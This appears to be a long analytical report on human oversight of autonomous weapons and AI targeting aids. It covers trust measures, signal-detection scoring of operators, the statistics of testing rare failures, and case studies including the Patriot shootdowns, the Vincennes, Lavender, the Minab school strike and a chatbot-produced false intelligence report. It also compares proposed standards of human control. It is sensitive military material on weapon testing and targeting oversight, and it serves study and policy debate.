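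One study derived three possible real-time signs of a pilot's trust in an agent: whether the pilot switched it off, how much the pilot checked on it, and how hard the pilot was working. Conventional questionnaires were used to validate these signs. The study matters because most earlier work on trust took place in simulators, where a mistake can't kill the participant, or concerned civil aviation.

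The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet worked out whether a given level of trust was appropriate, too high or too low. A pilot who rarely checks an agent may be complacent, or may have judged correctly that it is flying well. Researchers would need to know how well the agent was performing at each moment to tell the difference. The sample of nine pilots is also small, and if the questionnaires measure trust poorly, agreement with them is weak evidence that another measure works.

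### Why accuracy misleads

Even accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right, may not show whether the operator contributes anything. Suppose an operator must approve or reject 100 attacks selected by a munition, and 90 of them are right. An operator who approves all 100 will be 90% accurate without having changed any outcome.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
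| Wrong recommendations rejected | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 89 |

Operator A scores higher, but she accepts every recommendation, so her score equals the munition's reliability. If snow made half the recommendations wrong, she would score 50 out of 100. If Operator B still accepted correct recommendations and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as before, she would get 45 acceptances and 40 rejections right, for a score of 85.

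Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, provides a measure that separates the two operators. It assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how convincing it is. Her impressions of right recommendations form one bell curve and her impressions of wrong ones form another, equally wide. Her sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations:

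*d*′ = *z*(share of right recommendations accepted) − *z*(share of wrong recommendations accepted).

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. B accepted 81 of 90 right recommendations, or 90%, and two of ten wrong ones, or 20%, so

*d*′ = *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.20) = 1.28 − (−0.84) ≈ 2.1.

Someone who couldn't tell right recommendations from wrong ones would accept both at the same rate and have a sensitivity of zero. A accepted every recommendation, so her sensitivity should be zero, but the formula can't give her a score because *z*(1) is infinite. A common correction adds half a case to the accepted and rejected counts. This gives her a *d*′ of about 0.85, only because the test contained many more right recommendations than wrong ones. Testers should therefore also look at the raw counts.

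Sensitivity also separates skill from caution. An operator accepts a recommendation when her impression of it is above some cut-off, and she can raise the cut-off without getting any better at recognising tanks. If a training course only made B more cautious, so that she accepted just 5% of wrong recommendations, she would also accept only about 68% of right ones, and her *d*′ would still be 2.1.

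Which operator is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed target counts as 1 and a wrongful attack as 4, as in the earlier example, A's ten wrongful attacks total 40, while B's two wrongful attacks and nine missed targets total 17. B is better whenever a wrongful attack is more than 1.125 times as bad as a missed target. Accuracy gives the two errors equal weight, though hardly anyone believes they are equally bad when weapons are involved.

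The example, like real tests, also has too few wrong recommendations to measure B's response to them precisely. She saw only ten, so the 95% confidence interval for her acceptance rate on them runs from about 3% to 56%. That uncertainty alone would allow a *d*′ from 1.1 to 3.2. Testers can include more wrong recommendations, but people who see an error in every second trial will probably check more carefully than they would in the field.

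### The soldier trials

In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* reports that researchers at the university's Software Engineering Institute lead the center's effort to standardise AI engineering practices. An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey took on the job of measuring soldiers' trust in armed systems. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory's work with 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six kinds of event.

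| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with the armed robots projected for 2030 and for 2040 |
| Live demonstration | 10 | Watched drones in live fire, took them apart and heard explanations of their failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and a simulated armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night with simulated munitions |
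| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18 soldiers) or practised with an armed four-legged robot (6) |

The laboratory describes the equipment as lethal systems with "potential autonomous capabilities", so the soldiers may not have been using weapons that selected their own targets.

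In the live-fire event, the researchers assigned soldiers to three groups whose drones succeeded to different degrees. This would have been a good way to check whether trust followed performance. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it aligned its sights and completed a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues consider the broken drones an important data point on trust, but they don't report how the soldiers' trust changed.

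Researchers also spent a month alongside soldiers in the force-on-force exercise, from before their training until after the mock battles. They put audio recorders on commanders and operators, and cameras on the operators' uniforms. These may capture moments that a questionnaire misses, such as an operator telling her commander that she doesn't believe what the screen shows. The team was still analysing the recordings when it published.

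The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because the standard ones came mainly from civilians or from young military personnel with little experience of soldiers' operations. With help from experts at West Point, it asked soldiers to choose between an AI system and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as staying hidden, giving covering fire, guarding a flank and not firing on friendly troops.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions people tend to answer alike. If a questionnaire measures trust, its questions about trust should fall into groups that make sense together. The researchers found four groups in data from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the engineering event. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared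 with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that related negatively to the rest of the model.

Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version of the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust". They suspect that some questions were confusing or covered two things at once. The small sample may also have contributed, since only 67 soldiers took part in those three events and factor analysis is unstable with so few people. The largest programme of this kind has therefore not yet produced a dependable measure of soldiers' trust or shown whether that trust was calibrated.

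### What the Pentagon tells its testers

The center's main publication is a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice published it on April 11, 2025, and it emphasizes "system trustworthiness and operator trust", according to the catalogue record *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026).

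The Pentagon's broader guidebook of September 2025 gives non-binding advice on military autonomous systems in general, but excludes decision aids that don't act physically. For human–autonomy teams, the Pentagon recommends writing testable requirements for who has authority and how handover works. It also advises testers to measure perception, comprehension and projection, study how people and machines signal their intentions, account for operators' stress, workload and fatigue, and adapt the test to the person's role.

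- When a person is in the loop, they should test whether the interface communicates recommendations well enough for an informed decision.
- When a person is on the loop, they should test whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively.
- When no person is in the loop, they should test whether the system works reliably and stays within the commander's intent by itself.

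If testers follow the advice for people on the loop literally, their tests will leave out errors that the software doesn't detect. For example, a munition that labels a harvester as a tank with high confidence detects no anomaly and raises no alert. A test of supervision should therefore include such errors.

The department describes its models and measures of human–autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". It also calls solutions for oversight, interfaces and documentation immature for military autonomy. Current metrics come from single-use test cases that don't establish how to measure a team's effectiveness, and reaction time and accuracy may not be enough to measure it. This is hard to reconcile with the department's advice to use "established" metrics for situation awareness. SAGAT and similar methods are established for pilots and other operators of conventional systems,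 but the department expects validating measures of awareness and trust for human–autonomy teams to take significant investment.

Experts can find some weaknesses in the exchange between person and machine without measuring anyone. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they draw the loops of commands and feedback that keep a system safe, then ask what would happen if each command came at the wrong time or not at all. A team applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after it had passed its mandatory safety processes but before it flew. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some handover procedures were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the transfer from software to human safe may have been unsafe. The method depends heavily on the experts who apply it, and it doesn't give the probability of a failure.

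### Failures too rare to see

Suppose the commander wants to be 95% confident that the munition makes a grave error, such as attacking a tractor, in fewer than one use in 1,000. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance drops to 5% when

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a single failure. If one trial fails, they need more than 4,700 in all. A hundred trials without a failure are still consistent with an error rate of up to 3%. At ten minutes each, 3,000 flights would take 500 hours. If the munition destroys itself on its target, each full test also uses one up.

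The result holds only for the mix of conditions in the trials. If 30 of the 3,000 trials had snow on the ground, those 30 successes don't rule out an error rate in snow as high as 9.5%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 for each combination of snow or clear weather with towns or open ground, testers would need four sets of 3,000 trials. The Department of Defense estimates that the possible combinations of weather, terrain, traffic, threats and teammates could easily number in the billions or trillions. Flying over the same field 3,000 times doesn't help much, because the trials repeat one another. A software update may also invalidate the count.

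Simulators make it practical to run large numbers of trials. The department recommends tools that automatically vary the lighting, terrain and sensor noise, and others that search for conditions in which a system's behaviour changes sharply. Such a search can find failures much sooner than random trials, but testers can't use its results directly in the calculation above, because the search deliberately picks hard cases. Testers also have to confirm that the simulated snow affects the munition's camera as real snow does.

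An operator's ability to catch the munition's errors is even harder to measure. If the munition errs once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 realistic trials will include only about three errors, far too few to estimate how often she catches them. Testers can instead stage errors and multiply the munition's error rate by the share she misses. If she catches 80% and misses 20%, the combined rate of uncaught errors should be 1 in 5,000, which would take about 15,000 failure-free trials to demonstrate directly. But this calculation assumes that she catches rare errors as reliably as staged ones, which research on monitoring gives good reason to doubt.

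People may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate (2021) counts a system as trustworthy only if the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly, so this difference affects the assessment of the weapon as well as of its operator. He cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinical practice. Some researchers attribute this to a "laboratory effect". Similarly, an operator who expects a mislabelled harvester in the simulator will look for one, but she may not look as carefully on her fortieth uneventful flight over the village.

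## What went wrong in real operations

Operators in a trial know that a mistake will not kill anyone, so a trial may not show how they would supervise an armed machine in war. Some of the best evidence of that comes from the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, so in that mode it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

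### How the Patriot got its automatic mode

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few other objects at that height could be mistaken for Safeguard's targets, and its designers could accept a high risk of mistakes. The Patriot works much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly jets. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, took part in early studies which indicated that the automatic mode was too unreliable in ambiguous situations to use against aircraft. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode.

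In the 1991 Gulf War, Army crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a crew to work through the engagement by hand. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and Hawley thinks the Army became complacent. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of trouble if the Army kept relying on automatic mode, but he did not persuade the developers he spoke to.

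### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official British inquiry into how a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado on 23 March 2003. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning. The crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment queried the aircraft electronically and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator.

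The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and its failure to reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fit them. The inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed them to the known threat from Iraq. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

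The missing reply had two causes. Coalition aircraft could identify themselves with an encrypted code, called Mode 4, or an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the crew may have had no warning of it. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, although a power failure might have prevented replies in both modes. There were procedures for aircraft that could not identify themselves, but the Tornado's crew had no reason to follow them.

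When most aircraft in the sky are friendly, a missing transponder reply is weak evidence of an enemy. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 friendly aircraft pass for every anti-radiation missile, and that 1% of those aircraft have a broken transponder. Ten friendly aircraft will then fail to reply for every missile. The flight profile was supposed to distinguish aircraft from missiles, but the criteria were so broad that it did so less reliably than the symbol suggested.

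The crew had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached headquarters through a radio relay at another battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon was selecting its own targets. The inquiry's summary says the crew launched the missile but does not specify the firing mode, whereas Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the automatic mode.

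FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before. The inquiry calls them fully trained, but the Army had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little training on false alarms. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) said when he announced the findings to Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

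### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an additional check before the system fired. Units left the Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that it could not fire. According to Hawley, this precaution created the conditions for the second accident.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who coordinated the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the predicted position, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and killed the pilot.

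The director misunderstood the weapon's state as well as what was in the air. Hawley thinks he either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The director had probably given the same order many times in exercises, where its effect depended on a setting at another site. A display that showed what the next command would do, such as "ready = fire now", might have stopped him.

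Hawley's accounts differ on what the software got wrong. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the F/A-18 as misclassified, which would mean that the radar detected the aircraft and the software mislabeled it. In his 2017 account, the software labeled an object that did not exist. Narrower criteria might have prevented the first kind of error, but not necessarily the second, because a false track can match a missile's profile perfectly.

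### Who was to blame

According to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight. *Developing AI Trust* (2024), an article on testing, is closer to the board's view. It argues that in both cases the operators had the means and the time to find out that the tracks were not missiles. Both views can be partly right. The evidence may have been there, but crews who had learned to trust the system had little reason to search for it in the last minute.

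The board also criticised the Army for its "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and for training that emphasised rote drills over critical thinking. An Army Research Laboratory team, which began its assessment in 2004, traced the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Hawley has an interest in this conclusion because he had predicted the problem, but the British inquiry, which had no such interest, also found fault with the training and firing doctrine.

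Testing was unlikely to reveal such a rare error. According to *Developing AI Trust*, the Army had tested the Patriot with a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of live passes and hundreds of simulated flights. Coalition aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties. If the system endangered one friendly flight in 10,000, testers running 300 simulated flights would have had a 97% chance of seeing no errors, while 20,000 sorties would produce two on average.

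The crews needed to know how often the missile reports they acted on were wrong. US Patriots made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so those reports were wrong in 18% of cases. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a system can be safe for nearly every aircraft that passes and still be unreliable when it reports a missile.

### What changed after the shootdowns

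The Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, first took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this removed the Patriot from combat. No more missiles came. Failing to fire can also be deadly. In 1991, a Patriot failed to engage a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

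The Army later replaced the standby practice with a setting called Weapon Safe, under which the operator must approve each engagement instead of having to veto it. The Army also increased oversight of firing decisions, added similar incidents to training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that the courses were not much longer than before and that personnel rules still reassigned operators before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 kept occurring in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

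The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a check of each aircraft's transponder after take-off. The Ministry of Defence was implementing the recommendations in 2004.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The captain, not the ship's Aegis air-defence system, chose the target. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, discusses the case together with the Patriot shootdowns and the loss of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

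The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew remembered with what the ship had recorded.

| | What the crew believed | What the ship's data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Type | An Iranian F-14 fighter | An aircraft sending a civilian code |
| Flight path | Descending towards the ship | Climbing |

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the crew knew that Iran had F-14s at Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian flights also used. An operator reported a military identification code from the approaching aircraft. The inquiry thought the code might have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment set to that location. Several people then reported that the approaching aircraft was descending. One officer suggested it might be an airliner, but it did not answer the ship's radio warnings. The captain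 decided to fire less than four minutes after he learned of the possible threat.

The inquiry concluded that stress and expectation had led the crew to unconsciously distort correct data. If they had believed their instruments, 290 people would probably have lived. But the display design made the mistake easier, because the large screens did not show altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read a number on a small display, remember it and compare it with the next one.

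The inquiry recommended adding altitude to the large screens, and the Navy later funded a research programme on decisions under stress. The *Vincennes* shootdown was a reason to tell crews to trust the system's data over their own impressions, but the Patriot shootdowns were a reason to tell them to question the system. Neither instruction works in both cases, so crews need to know which parts of a system's output are measurements, such as altitude, and which are inferences made by the software, such as "anti-radiation missile".

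### Lavender

More recent failures involve AI targeting and intelligence aids, which are not autonomous weapons because nothing happens until a person orders an attack.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the outlet that, early in the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army had reportedly approved wide use of the list after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the report's description of these officers as a "rubber stamp".

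The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to verify independently that each target was lawful. Both this reply and the officers' account could be accurate, since the military described what analysts are supposed to do and the officers described what happened in practice. Because the military rejected the officers' account, it presented these rules as existing practice rather than as a correction.

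If the officers were right, what they checked is more troubling than how quickly they checked it. Suppose the list has 1,000 names, 100 of them wrong, and ten of the wrong names belong to women. Twenty seconds is long enough to check each person's sex properly, but that check would remove only those ten names, leaving 90 wrong names among 990, or 9.1% instead of 10%. To find the other 90, an officer would have to look at the evidence connecting each man to an armed group.

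### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

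According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, the Pentagon opened an investigation in March and had not published its findings by late October. The explanations of what went wrong therefore come from press reports, which rely mostly on unnamed sources.

The building had once been a naval facility. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. The analyst recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the military's official target database, and commanders never saw the note. People reviewed the site several times without updating the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old.

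Bloomberg's sources, cited by EconoTimes, said that military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that the Maven Smart System, targeting and command software from the US company Palantir, included it among its recommended targets. They said some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They also said the software had cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site.

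None of this establishes that AI caused the strike. A person compiling the list by hand from the same database could have chosen the same building. AI may have made the error harder to catch by leaving people less time to examine each site, but that is an inference. It is unclear whether Central Command carried out an optional check of the intelligence behind each target. Maven included Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic, but the press reports don't establish what it contributed to this recommendation.

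David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have approved a strike on a "Revolutionary Guard facility" without knowing it was a school.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Keating reports that Palantir upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before it makes a recommendation. A second review helps only if it uses information beyond the old record. Software that could read the 2019 note, or compare the site with recent pictures and public maps, might have raised an alarm.

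### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report had identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing people familiar with it. One source said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

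Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, which military readers were used to relying on, and circulated the report.

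Armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that a chatbot had helped produce it and had got the cargo wrong, and the military called off the operation. Nobody has explained publicly what made them look again. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

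Nobody outside knows whether the analyst ignored signs of a mistake or saw none, so Keating goes further than the evidence in calling the incident a textbook example of automation bias. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts had always passed on claims without saying how uncertain they were, and that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. The formatting step fits her description, because it turned one chatbot's guess into a document that looked like any other.

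The Pentagon did not reply to CNN's questions, so it is not known whether procedures changed. A simple measure would be to mark AI-generated statements in a report and attach the original manifest, so readers could check the cargo before aircraft took off.

### What the cases share

The failures occurred at different steps, and the people involved had very different amounts of control.

| Case | Time to decide | What inaction would have meant | Step that failed |
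|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | About a minute | A launch, if in automatic mode | The target profile was too broad, and the identification systems failed |
| F/A-18 | Not published | No launch before the order; a launch after it | The director misunderstood what his order would do |
| *Vincennes* | Under four minutes | No attack | The crew misread correct data |
| Lavender | About 20 seconds, reportedly | No attack | The check did not test for the likely error |
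| Minab | Unknown | No attack | A correction never reached the target database |
| Chinese ship | Unknown | No boarding | A chatbot's guess reached commanders as ordinary intelligence |

In every case except the *Vincennes*, people received a wrong conclusion that looked the same as a correct one, and the evidence that could have corrected it was missing or was somewhere they did not look. More reviewers would not necessarily have helped. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors independently will together miss only 4%, but if both rely on the same outdated record, they will both miss every error in it.

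The Patriot cases are the most relevant to weapons that select their own targets, because the Patriot can do so. They involved a broad target profile, little time to veto an attack, and an operator who lost track of the weapon's mode. Any of these problems could recur with the munition over the village. The Patriot had advantages that the munition lacks, including a trained crew at a fixed site. But it defended people against missiles that could kill them within minutes, so its crews had a much stronger reason to fire quickly.

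The targeting aids are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. Officials stopped the boarding because they still had time to ask questions, whereas an operator-supervised weapon would have gone ahead. An autonomous weapon might avoid some of a targeting aid's errors, since it observes the target at the moment of attack instead of relying on a seven-year-old image. That would have helped in Minab only if the weapon could tell a school from a naval building. The weapon can still make the same mistake if its operators load old coordinates or an old no-strike list.

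These cases are not a sound basis for estimating how often people fail to catch a machine's errors, because a destroyed aircraft or school is hard to hide, while an error that an operator catches usually leaves only a log entry. The incident with the Chinese ship became known because people talked to reporters.

Suppose operators catch 95 of every 100 serious errors. If all five they miss become public, but only one in 50 of those they catch does, outsiders will hear of five disasters and about two successes. They would conclude that operators catch 29% of errors rather than 95%. Some missed errors also stay hidden, for example when nobody investigates who died in a remote strike, and these would lower the true figure. Armed forces could narrow the uncertainty by recording every vetoed or corrected target and what prompted the decision, as airlines do with near misses.

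## How much understanding is enough to use force

An armed force that logged every vetoed attack could work out how often its operators catch a weapon's errors, but it would still have to decide how much an operator must know before supervising a weapon. Campaigners, governments and the Red Cross have proposed different answers, all based on duties that apply to anyone who attacks with any weapon.

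### What the law requires an attacker to know

Most of these duties appear in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts its basic rules.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rules on precautions require them to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm as far as feasible. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

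These rules do not require certainty. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, and that commanders have to decide using the information reasonably available to them at the time. Britain applies the rule on doubt only where substantial doubt remains. In 2003, the judges who tried the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. Under that test, attackers are not excused for not knowing something a quick check would have revealed.

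For the munition near the village, the duties translate into different knowledge for the commander and the operator.

| Duty | What the commander needs to know | What the operator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Which civilian vehicles fit the target profile, and how many are in the area | Whether this object is a tank, and whether its crew is surrendering |
| Proportionality | What destroying a tank is worth at this stage of the battle | Who is within range of the blast now |
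| Precautions | Whether another weapon, place or hour would endanger fewer people | Whether another pass or another camera would settle a doubt |
| Cancelling | How to reach the operator when the plan changes | The last moment an abort will work, and whether the link still holds |

The protocol assigns the duties of verification and proportionality to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, which usually means the commander. It doesn't limit the duty to cancel to those people, so an operator who only watches has that duty too. But she may be unable to judge proportionality alone. She can see the people on the road but may not know the tank's military value, while the commander knows its value but can't see the people. Neither can make the judgement in the 20 seconds before a dive unless they have agreed beforehand how much risk to civilians a tank would justify.

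### The proposed standards

The most demanding standard comes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that opposes autonomous weapons. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, by ICRAC's chair, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, sets five conditions. When an attack begins, the weapon's commander or operator needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the area being attacked, and must be able to notice and respond to any changes since the attack was planned. That person should also stay mentally engaged in the attack, have enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and have a quick way to stop the attack.

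In 2013, the British group Article 36 proposed a more modest standard. The operator needs "adequate contextual information" about the target area and must know why the system suggested a particular object, what the mission is for, and what effects the weapon will have. A person must start the attack with a positive action and be accountable for the outcome.

The US standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. US delegates told the Geneva arms talks in 2018 that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. The directive covers a weapon's design, testing and fielding as well as its use, so people can exercise some of the required judgment years before an attack.

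The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It wants states to limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use of all other autonomous weapons, use them only where civilians are absent, and supervise them effectively. Since 2022, the UK has required "context-appropriate human involvement", by which it means either real-time supervision or control through limits people set beforehand.

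| Standard | What a person must know | When |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | The full situation in the target area, including changes since the planning | When each attack starts, and until it ends |
| Article 36 | The context, the reason for the suggested target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects | Before a person starts the attack |
| United States | Enough for "appropriate" judgment, with no stated minimum | At any stage from design to use |
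| ICRC | How the weapon will behave and what it may strike in that place | At activation, then during supervision |
| UK | Enough for involvement that suits the context | During the attack, or when setting limits |

An operator could meet part of the Article 36 standard while failing the similar ICRAC one. Someone who presses "attack" without thinking has taken the positive action that Article 36 requires, but not the active mental part that ICRAC requires. Only Article 36 explicitly requires the operator to know why the system suggested the target. Sharkey's wording for ICRAC covers awareness of the target area, so an operator could know everything about a farmyard except that the munition has labelled the harvester a tank. This omission matters little if a person chooses every target, as Sharkey wants, but it would matter a great deal if a government applied his wording to a weapon that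 selects its own targets.

### Why Sharkey rejects the veto

Sharkey divides the control of weapons into five levels.

1. A person deliberates about the target before every attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses.
3. Software selects one target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. Software selects and attacks without a person.

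He accepts level 1, accepts level 2 if the person has time to deliberate, and rejects the other levels. Even at level 2, he worries about ranked lists, because people may just take the top entry.

His reasons come from the psychology of fast, automatic thinking, which people rely on when they lack the time or attention to deliberate. People thinking this way suppress doubt, invent intentions, favour whatever a computer suggests and ignore missing evidence. In one of his examples, someone watching farm workers load rakes onto a truck may see rifles. In another, a man firing a gun may look hostile until a wider view shows a wolf going after his goats.

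Sharkey also cites an experiment by Missy Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, people who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate. This is good evidence against hurried approval, but it doesn't establish that level 3 is always worse than level 2, because time and information may matter more than the level. An operator with ten minutes to examine one suggestion can deliberate more than one with 20 seconds to choose from five. In the planning experiments described earlier, people rejected wrong advice more reliably when the display gave reasons and predicted outcomes.

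He also blames the fast veto for both Patriot shootdowns. That explanation fits the Tornado shootdown, where the Patriot crew had about a minute, better than the F/A-18 shootdown, where the director gave an order without realising that it would cause a launch.

### The objection that nobody has full awareness

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, objected in 2015 that soldiers have rarely had the awareness that ICRAC asks for. A definition of human control that excludes most weapons in history cannot help identify what is new about autonomous ones.

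An artillery shell may fly for a minute, and nobody can call it back. A cruise missile travelling at 880 km/h needs 30 minutes to cover 440 kilometres. The people who fire these weapons know what they are aiming at, but not who will be near it on impact. If someone enters the target area every 20 minutes on average, as assumed earlier, an area that was empty at launch has a 95% chance of still being empty when the shell lands, but only a 22% chance when the missile arrives.

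Defenders of a stricter standard can concede all this and still point to a difference from ordinary weapons. The crew of the cruise missile chose a particular building, but the commander who launches the munition has chosen only a description of a target. That commander is uncertain about which target the machine will select, as well as about bystanders.

The machine may also reduce the older uncertainty, because it looks at the area again just before it strikes. If both weapons take 30 minutes to reach their targets, someone will have entered the missile's target area in 78% of cases. If people enter the munition's target area just as often, and it detects a visitor nine times in ten and breaks off, it will dive with an undetected visitor present on about 8% of flights. If it also picks the wrong object on 12% of flights, as in the earlier example, and the two errors are independent, at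 least one of them will occur on about 19% of flights.

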